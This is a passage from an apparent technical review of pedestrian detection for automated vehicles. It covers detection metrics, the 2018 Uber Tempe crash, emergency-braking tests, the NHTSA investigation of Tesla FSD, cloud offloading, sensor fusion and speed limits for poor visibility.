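If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is in its path exceeds 1 per cent. False alarms still matter because there are so many chances for them. At 10 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 images, most of them with nobody in the car's path. Braking by mistake in one frame out of 10,000 would mean almost four needless stops an hour.

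Willers and colleagues object that average scores also don't account for distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road loses its last chance to stop in time if it fails to detect a pedestrian at 21 metres, but that miss counts no more than one at 80 metres, and distant people usually outnumber near ones.

Feifel and colleagues measured what this does to a comparison of detectors. They trained four designs 11 times each and divided the clearly visible people in the CityPersons validation images into 348 near ones, within about 22 metres, and 1,269 far ones. They also calculated a score that counts only "ghost" detections as false alarms, meaning boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. The average log-average miss rates were:

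| Design | Reasonable subset | Far people | Near people | Near people, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The scores on the reasonable subset closely follow those for far people. FPN-ResNet-50 has the worst average on that subset but the second-best average for near people, by either measure. MDLA-UP-34 is second-best on the subset and worst in the last column. The differences for near people are small, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs.

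A detector can find every near person, but only with frequent ghosts. With the confidence threshold lowered to 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 near people, and the other seven missed one each. When each detector was set to the highest threshold that kept its number of missed near people to a minimum, the lowest ghost rate was 0.48 per image, or almost five ghosts a second at 10 frames a second.

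Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) point out in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that box overlap can also be a poor guide to safety. Suppose a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same height but 24 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.6, so it counts as a detection, although it leaves out 16 pixels of the person's width. With the 1,500-pixel camera, those 16 pixels are 27 centimetres at 25 metres. A box 80 pixels wide and 120 tall that contains the whole person has an IoU of 0.42, so it counts as a miss, although a car that stays out of the box would not hit the person.

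Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole true box. They propose enlarging every predicted box by the largest factor needed to cover the true box in the training images. This can correct badly placed boxes, but it can't help when the detector misses a person, because there is no box to enlarge.

### Weighting people by danger

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a weight between 0 and 1 based on distance and time to collision. They calculate all the positions that the car and the pedestrian could reach, and define the time to collision, T, as the earliest moment at which the two sets overlap. The weights are:

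κ(distance) = 1 − (d / d(max))²

κ(time) = 1 − (T / T(max))²

κ = [2 · κ(time) + κ(distance)] / 3

People beyond the distance limit d(max) and the time-to-collision limit T(max) are treated as being in no immediate danger. If the limits were, for example, 40 metres and 4 seconds, a person 10 metres away with a time to collision of 1 second would have a weight of 0.94. If the time to collision were 3 seconds at the same distance, perhaps because the car was moving slowly, the weight would be 0.60. The weight includes distance so that a person near a slow car still counts, since the car may speed up.

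They then used the weights in training. Their detectors learn with the focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that a network already handles well:

loss = −α · (1 − p)^(2 − κ) · log p

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and α is a constant. When p is 0.7, raising κ from 0 to 1 more than triples the loss, so training gives more weight to people in danger.

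The test images came from nuScenes, a driving dataset. Only 159 of about 7,700 pedestrians, or 2.1 per cent, were in the critical zone, meaning less than 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. A detector could miss all 159 and lose only about two percentage points of overall recall. The weighting raised the FCOS detector's recall in the critical zone from 91.8 to 95.0 per cent, while its recall for people outside any danger zone fell from 64.9 to 64.4 per cent. For the RetinaNet detector, recall in the critical zone rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent.

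These gains amount to about five more people for FCOS and four for RetinaNet, so they need confirmation on a larger set. FCOS also had a precision of only 32 per cent. A simpler version that used distance alone reached the same critical recall for FCOS, with slightly lower precision.

### Does darkness affect some people more?

Li, Chen and colleagues designed their study to compare groups of pedestrians. Two annotators labelled people as adults or children and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. Labels for lighter and darker skin already existed for BDD100K. The average miss rates of the eight detectors were:

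| Group | Day | Night | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 18.9 |
| Children | 41.2% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 19.9 |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 16.8 |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% | 16.0 |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% | 19.3 |

The gap in miss rate between children and adults is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It is much less certain that darkness widens the gap. At night it grew by three percentage points on average, but it shrank for three of the eight detectors. The night results include only 71 children, so each detector's miss rate for children has a margin of error of about 11 points. In relative terms, misses increased more for adults, doubling at night while children's rose by about half.

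Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors miss more children because children are smaller in the image. The bounding-box sizes fit this explanation, but the study did not test it directly by comparing children and adults of equal pixel height. Even if size explains the whole gap, the danger to children remains. With the 1,500-pixel camera, a one-metre child at 30 metres appears as small as an adult at 51 metres, but the car has 21 metres less to stop.

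On average, miss rates did not differ significantly by skin tone, either by day or at night. At night, the detectors missed slightly fewer people with darker skin, but that result is based on 119 people with darker skin, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction. Male and female pedestrians had almost equal miss rates by day, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more females, for reasons the study does not establish.

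*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found no clear sign that darkness widens the gap in detection between skin tones. It tested a detector on photographs of people labelled by skin tone. The detector did about equally well for lighter and darker skin in photographs labelled as dimly lit, but better for lighter skin in well-lit ones. Artificially darkening photographs worsened detection for every skin tone, and people with lighter skin were still detected better.

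## What crashes and braking tests show

The crash that prompted Yang and colleagues' letter happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A self-driving test car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. She died at the scene. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data.

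### What the Uber car detected

The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser light, and both time the reflections, so neither needs daylight or street lamps.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, the car needed about 38 metres to stop. The software then gave her a series of labels:

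| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle or other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
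| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's label to predict its movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. An object's earlier positions could correct these predictions, but the software discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that did not seem to be heading into the car's path.

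The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian and used their measured speed.

### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to react. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

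After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have reached the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. Under Uber's limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build to that level, longer than the car had, so it would have reached her at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast.

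Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they did not test how darkness would have affected the sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

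The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

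### Did poor images cause the crash?

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, call the effect of data quality on accuracy "the critical reason for the Uber accident". They relied on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* from May 2018, which mentions the woman's dark clothes, the lack of side reflectors on her bicycle, and a stretch of road not directly lit by the street lamps. They infer that these conditions degraded the camera images and could have severely reduced the network's accuracy.

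The camera images seem to have been poor. In the recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes. The car was then about 38 metres away, so a system relying on those images alone would have had no distance to spare. But the investigators found that the area was considerably more visible than it looked in the recording. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could make out a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres, though she was looking for one. An attentive operator could therefore probably have seen the woman in time.

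But poor camera images do not explain why the car failed to brake. According to the same preliminary report, radar and lidar had registered her about six seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control. The final report, published before the letter, attributes every label in its timeline to radar or lidar and does not list image quality as a cause or contributing factor.

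Uber later ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The recorded data must therefore have contained enough information to recognise her. This resembles the experiments in which retraining recovered accuracy on unchanged images.

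The simulation fits the other half of Yang and colleagues' rule better, because the data stayed the same and the software improved. But Uber ran the test itself and had also changed how the software predicted paths and when it braked, so the result does not show how much a better network alone would have helped. Clearer camera images might also have steadied the labels, since the software combined all three types of sensor, but the NTSB did not test this.

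### Braking tests at 40 km/h

Many ordinary cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which detects a person ahead and brakes without input from the driver. Testers usually drive a car towards a dummy on a track and record whether the car stops. The result depends on the headlights, the sensors, the network, the rules for deciding when to brake, and the brakes. As the Uber crash shows, a car can hit someone its sensors detected in time, so a failed run does not prove that the network missed the dummy.

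The American Automobile Association tested four cars at 25 mph (40 km/h): the Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. An adult dummy crossed their path at a right angle on a dry track, by day and at night. The AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night tests, compared with none in 2019. The procedure was designed to match the earlier one, so the improvement is probably real. Its cause is unclear, because carmakers could have improved the headlights, cameras, networks or braking rules since then.

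The AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. By day, the cars avoided the dummy 95 per cent of the time. At night, the clothing helped in some cases, but in others the cars failed to detect the dummy at all.

The IIHS tests of reflective clothing, mentioned earlier, also varied the lighting. The researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing adult dummy, with no road lighting or with 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. The US government recommends 20 lux. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run except one, in which it still slowed by more than 80 per cent. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. With low-beam headlights, those two cars reduced their speed by the following averages:

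| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The results for black clothing fit the claim that better images reduce error. Each car kept the same sensors, network and brakes, and both cars slowed more as the light increased. On the unlit road, high beams raised the average speed reduction from 0 to 40 per cent for the CR-V and from 30 to 68 per cent for the CX-5.

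With white clothing, however, more light on the road did not always lead to more braking. The CR-V did not react without road lighting, cut its speed by 95 per cent at 10 lux, but cut it by only 62 per cent at 20 lux. The CX-5 slowed slightly less as the light increased. These figures are averages over repeated runs, so a 62 per cent reduction could mean moderate braking every time or a mixture of full stops and failures.

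The Forester's results show that a production car could handle conditions in which the other two failed. The Forester doesn't necessarily have a stronger network, because the three cars may also differ in their sensors and braking rules.

Even a car with a good official rating could fail. Before these tests, IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" at avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummies in that rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers. When the dummy wore all black on an unlit road, the CR-V did not slow at all with its low beams on.

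The German motoring club ADAC tested emergency braking in six current car models, from makers including BYD and Tesla, in October 2026. Reflective clothing again caused problems in the dark, and ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) describes systems reacting too late or not at all. Together with the American tests, these results suggest that the weakness is not limited to one manufacturer or market. Reflective clothing looks bright in headlights, so a lack of light cannot explain the failures. The glare may saturate the camera's pixels, or the network may have seen too few people dressed this way during training, but the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

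All these tests also took place at low speed. At 40 km/h on a dry road, a car needs about 14 metres to stop, compared with 38 metres at the Uber car's speed. A system that passes at 40 km/h may therefore detect people too late on a faster road.

### What happens on real roads

Crash records cover speeds, clothing and weather that track tests leave out. IIHS research found that pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so PAEB helps least in conditions where many pedestrians die.

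PAEB's benefit in better light is greater than the overall figure of 27 per cent. Suppose that, without PAEB, a quarter of pedestrian crashes would happen on dark roads, where the system prevents none. It would then have to prevent 36 per cent of the other crashes to reduce the total by 27 per cent.

The negligible effect on dark roads is compatible with the AAA's 60 per cent, because the crash research predates the AAA's tests of 2024 and 2025 models and real drivers often travel faster than 40 km/h. The difference between dark and lit roads also does not isolate the effect of image quality, since drivers may go faster on empty roads at night and pedestrians may behave differently. The crash data show that the whole system is less effective in the dark, as one would expect if darkness causes missed detections, but they do not show how many crashes began with a missed detection.

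### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a more direct link between poor images and crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

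NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the agency had identified nine such crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

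The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It will examine whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is therefore a failure to notice poor images and warn about them, rather than a failure to detect an object.

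Tesla says that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, as FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports. The company began updating its warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which vehicles. Tesla has also announced a method called "direct photon counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

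In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla many further questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how visibility affects the performance of a system already on the road. The request also asks for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The investigation's definition of reduced visibility generally excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

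Tesla had until 12 August to reply to NHTSA's July request or face daily fines, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. NHTSA had not reached a final decision when it sent the request.

The nine crashes make it plausible that degraded images contribute to real accidents, but they cannot show how much poor visibility raises the risk. The agency selected them because visibility was poor, and calculating crash rates would require knowing how far Teslas drive with FSD in fog or glare and in clear conditions. The count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify all the relevant crashes.

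### A braking standard for new cars

In September 2026, NHTSA published the first results of its pedestrian protection tests, which estimate injuries to the head, hips and legs when a car's bodywork hits a person (*Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*). The 102 models that passed may cause less harm in a collision, but the tests don't measure whether a car detects a pedestrian or brakes before impact. NHTSA evaluates pedestrian braking separately.

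A 2024 federal rule will require new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians and to avoid hitting them in a series of tests. The rule set a deadline of September 2029 for major carmakers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also seeking comments on the risks of unexpected and needless braking. Despite the title's wording, the extension is still a proposal.

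In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, opposes the delay. She argues that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She also cites the agency's own estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives a year, and finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars.

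A car can have automatic braking and still fail the new standard in the dark, so the 90 per cent figure does not resolve the agency's concern. But the weak results of 2025 models do not prove that carmakers would have missed a deadline four years later. The AAA's results at 40 km/h improved from 0 to 60 per cent in six years, although we can't infer from this how quickly cars will improve at higher speeds.

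## How a vehicle can respond when image quality falls

When its camera images get worse, a car can accept weaker evidence that a pedestrian is ahead, send the images to a stronger network, rely more on other sensors, or slow down and involve the driver. Whether a response helps depends on why the poor images cause errors.

### Accepting weaker evidence

Kees and colleagues lower the detector's confidence threshold when image quality falls. They start from L, their score for how closely an image's properties resemble those of the training images, and calculate:

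threshold = ½ + ½ · tanh[0.15 · (L − 33)], with a maximum of 0.7

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the threshold approaches zero as L falls. An image with a score of 33, roughly the median for the training images, gets a threshold of 0.5. At a score of 28 the threshold is 0.18, and at 23 it is 0.05.

They trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and DETR, to find pedestrians in BDD100K images. They then compared this rule with a fixed threshold of 0.7, averaging recall and precision over the images:

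| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

For YOLOv11, the average share of people missed fell from 57.2 to 52.6 per cent. Recall rose in 377 images, while precision fell in 25 and rose in two.

The comparison does not show that the quality score is useful. The adjusted threshold never exceeds 0.7, so the detector keeps every box it kept before, and recall cannot fall. The rule also lowers the threshold for more than half of ordinary images, because the median training image gets a threshold of 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might have found as many people with no more false alarms, but Kees and colleagues did not test one.

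The rule works only if the detector still produces a box for a missed person but scores it too low. If scores were true probabilities, the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm would determine one threshold for all images, whatever their quality. Lowering the threshold for poor images makes sense if poor quality pushes scores below the true probabilities. The results are compatible with this, since YOLOv11's few detections in low-scoring images were usually right. But a lower threshold cannot recover a person for whom the detector produces no usable box. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkest aerial images, detection failed at every threshold.

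Kees and colleagues also point out that if an image were completely corrupted, their system would always report a pedestrian ahead and the car would never set off. They compare this to the paradox that the safest automated vehicle is one that doesn't drive at all. Constant false detections are more dangerous when the car is already moving at speed, because mud on the lens could trigger an emergency stop on a motorway. A practical version would therefore need a minimum threshold for image quality and a different response to images that fall below it.

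### Sending images to a stronger network

In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the car estimates how likely its own network is to misread an image. If the estimated error is too high, it sends the image to the stronger network at a base station, which takes longer because of the upload. With ρ for the share of images sent, the averages are:

delay = (1 − ρ) · delay(car) + ρ · delay(station)

error = (1 − ρ) · error(car) + ρ · error(station)

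Sending more images lowers the average error, so the scheme sends as many as the time limit T allows:

ρ = [T − delay(car)] / [delay(station) − delay(car)], with a maximum of 1

Limiting the average delay does not ensure that each answer arrives in time. Suppose the limit is 1 second, the car's network takes 0.5 seconds and the base station takes 2 seconds. Under the formula, the car sends one image in three to the base station. The average delay is then 1 second, but every answer from the base station arrives a second late.

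Yang and colleagues report that their scheme removes around 50 per cent of the error when 20 cars share the base station. This result comes from a simulation with the assumed error formula, in which the base station's network makes a fifth as many errors as the car's. Sending every image would then remove 80 per cent of the error, so removing 50 per cent means sending about five eighths of the images. If the base station's network made half as many errors as the car's, sending every image would remove only 50 per cent.

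### Checking the time limit

The scheme also depends on how long the car can wait for an answer. In Yang and colleagues' example, a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead. The car keeps its speed v until the network identifies the person, then brakes at a constant rate a. It must not reach the crossing point, D metres ahead, before the pedestrian has cleared it after t seconds. Their first lemma gives the limit as:

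T = t − √[2(v · t − D) / a]

They list a speed of 55 km/h (15.3 metres per second), a distance of 20 metres and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. The pedestrian walks 5 metres at 1 metre per second, so t is 5 seconds:

T = 5 − √[2 × (76.4 − 20) / 2.5] = 5 − 6.7 = −1.7 seconds

The negative limit means that the car should have started braking 1.7 seconds before it took the image. When braking this gently, it needs 46.7 metres to stop but has only 20, so no network, however accurate, could produce a result in time.

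Yang and colleagues also let the car start braking before it has identified the pedestrian, and this "pre-braking" raises their limit to 1.49 seconds. But by then the braking car has reached the pedestrian's path, still travelling at 42 km/h, so identifying the pedestrian at that moment is useless. They also set the probability of pre-braking to e^(−T), where T is the limit without pre-braking. With their values, this formula gives about 5.6, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

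With the listed values, the car would not hit the pedestrian. The pedestrian needs 3 seconds to reach the car's path, but a 5-metre-long car travelling at a steady 55 km/h would have passed after about 1.7 seconds.

Harder braking exposes an error in the formula. At 7 metres per second squared, the formula gives an allowable wait of 0.99 seconds, but only because the car rolls backwards in the calculation after it has stopped. The car needs 16.7 of the 20 metres to stop, which leaves 0.22 seconds for the network.

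The simulated saving is therefore no evidence that offloading would prevent a crash in the situation Yang and colleagues describe. Offloading could still help in other situations, depending on real networks and their delays. A later paper, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving with RICS-Assisted MEC* (2025), makes a similar assumption about accuracy, setting the car's accuracy at any given image quality to a fixed fraction of the base station's.

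### Offloading on a real road

*Managing Bandwidth* (2024) compares the EfficientDet family of detectors on a chip of the kind used in cars and on a data-centre processor. On the car chip, the small version, D1, takes 136 milliseconds per image and scores 40.2 mAP on COCO. The larger D5 scores 51.2 mAP but takes 1,067 milliseconds. In a data centre, D5 would take 117 milliseconds including the transfer, assuming an upload speed of 200 megabits per second and a network round trip of 12 milliseconds.

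Real mobile connections can be much worse. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides which camera images to send and which larger network should process them. The system also always runs a small detector in the car, and uses its result if the remote result misses the 150-millisecond deadline. In simulations based on recorded drives, the system raised average accuracy across five cameras and a program that predicts how road users will move by up to 15.6 percentage points.

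They then manually drove a car with three cameras for two hours. During a five-minute stretch with good reception, 88 per cent of requests succeeded and average accuracy rose by 4.1 points. Over the whole drive, upload speeds mostly ranged from 0.8 to 56 megabits a second, and round trips usually took more than 60 milliseconds. Schafhalter and colleagues suspect a problem with their antenna, and their server was 600 miles away, so a more reliable antenna and a closer server might give better results.

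The slow upload can force a trade-off between image quality and model strength. An uncompressed input for the mid-sized EfficientDet D4 contains 25.2 megabits. If preparing the image, running the model and the round trip leave 75 milliseconds for the upload, one camera needs a connection of about 340 megabits a second. Schafhalter and colleagues therefore let the system compress images, sometimes with JPEG. In Yang and colleagues' terms, this lowers Q to get a higher D. The trade may be worthwhile because mild compression often does little harm, but it could affect the detection of small, distant pedestrians more.

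Late answers can also reduce accuracy when no wireless connection is involved. In *Quality at the Tail of Machine Learning Inference*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022) counted answers that missed a time limit as errors. One image classifier met a limit of 392 milliseconds for 90 per cent of its answers. Under that limit, its accuracy of 81.5 per cent fell by about 13 percentage points in the worst case.

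*Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) modelled offloading for a fleet in New York City. It allowed 100 milliseconds for immediate reactions and 300 milliseconds for slower decisions, but the longer limit applied only if the car could react to emergencies on its own. In dense areas, 5G upload capacity ran out early. Even with 5G-Advanced, its planned successor, one cell could serve only about 27 cars sending 25 megabits a second each. A remote model may therefore help a car plan its route through a foggy junction, but emergency braking has to work without it.

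### Deciding when the small network is enough

A car that sends only difficult images to a data centre must be able to tell which images are difficult. Early-exit networks do this with extra classifiers, called exits, placed partway through their layers. If an exit's confidence is high enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs them, either on the same device or in the data centre.

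In *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021) added three exits to MobileNetV2 and required a confidence of at least 0.8 to stop at an exit. They tested the network on Caltech-256 photographs with five strengths of blur and five of noise. They also trained separate exits for blurred and noisy images, leaving the shared layers unchanged, and used a small classifier to choose which set to use for each image.

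The specialised exits made the network more accurate on the distortion they were trained on. They also let the device classify more of those images itself, except at the strongest blur. At that level, the exits trained only on clean photographs were overconfident. They kept more images on the device, including ones they should have passed on, and misclassified more of them.

Avoiding the data centre also saved time, though how much depended on the connection. From Rio de Janeiro, getting an answer could take less than 0.3 seconds with a server in São Paulo and more than 3 seconds with one in Paris.

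Khazem (2026), in *SAFE-KD*, is more optimistic about confidence as a signal. In tests on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at severity 3, a standard early-exit network had an error score of 35.4 at its first exit and 22.1 at its last. Khazem reports that corruption lowers the first exits' confidence, so more images continue to the deeper layers. SAFE-KD sets the confidence thresholds to keep the error rate among early answers below a chosen limit. But this guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to set the thresholds, and an unfamiliar kind of fog or dirt breaks that assumption. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports a similar weakness in its method.

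The two findings are compatible, because moderate damage may lower confidence while severe damage produces confident mistakes. A separate measure of image quality, such as L, could catch some of these mistakes if it responds to the kind of damage that misleads the network.

### Adding other sensors

A second sensor can supply information that the camera image lacks, and it helps most if it fails under different conditions from the camera. If the two sensors each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians independently, only 1 per cent of pedestrians are missed by both. If half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as distance, more than 5 per cent are missed by both.

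Sensors do have different strengths:

- Thermal cameras record a person's outline by day and at night, whereas ordinary cameras capture colour and texture best by day (*Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, 2026).
- Near-infrared cameras can record texture at night if the car lights the scene with infrared lamps.
- Gated cameras, which time their shutters to record light returning from chosen distances, work well in fog and low light, according to *SAMFusion* (2025).
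- Radar works well in rain and at long range.

Visible and thermal cameras also share weaknesses. In *Progressive Pixel-Neighborhood Deformable Cross-Attention for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026), a detector using both kinds of image missed a very small pedestrian who had little visible texture and covered only a few pixels in the thermal image. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) points out that visible and thermal images are often misaligned, so a person's heat may appear beside their visible outline.

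Bad weather weakens lidar and radar too. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar, a set of drives recorded with a camera, lidar and a radar that also measures height. They found that severe weather often left only a few reflections from an object. Simply adding the camera to detectors that already used lidar and radar helped little in bad weather and sometimes made them worse, because snow or rain on the lens blocked parts of the image.

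Their remedy estimates the reliability, R, of each part of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the camera's features there by:

0.2 + 0.8 · R

A fully reliable region keeps its full influence, while a blocked one keeps a fifth of it. This weighting improved the three-dimensional detection score by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. On K-Radar, Park and colleagues scored only the detection of sedans, which are larger than people, so the gain for pedestrians could differ. Almost half of the K-Radar sequences mix blocked and clear regions, which the method can weight separately but a single quality score for the whole frame cannot distinguish.

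Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive mainly by sight and that cameras are cheap. Images also contain the detail needed to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Every extra sensor adds cost, needs calibration and can produce readings that conflict with the others. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected the woman in time, but the software predicted her path incorrectly, so more sensors do not make up for poor processing.

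This argument is strongest when the image still contains the person and a better network could find them, and weakest when glare or fog has removed the person from the image. The crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation happened in such conditions, though the investigation has not established whether radar would have prevented them.

### Slowing down

Yang and colleagues conclude that a car should slow down in bad weather or poor light, because offloading cannot keep the error low enough within the time available. Slowing down does not depend on a better network or a second sensor, but the car needs an estimate of how far ahead it can reliably detect people, and it must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

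With the half-second delay and the two braking rates used earlier, the highest safe speeds are:

| Reliable detection distance | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 74 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 23 km/h |

Halving the detection distance reduces the safe speed by about a third. A slower car also captures more images per metre of road and can brake later, when the pedestrian is closer and larger in the image. It still cannot stop in time if a person steps out from behind a parked van inside its stopping distance.

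### Monitors that can trigger a response

A car needs a way to detect when it should slow down. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety monitors, components that check for dangerous conditions while a system is running and trigger a corrective action. Monitors should be simple so that they are less likely to fail.

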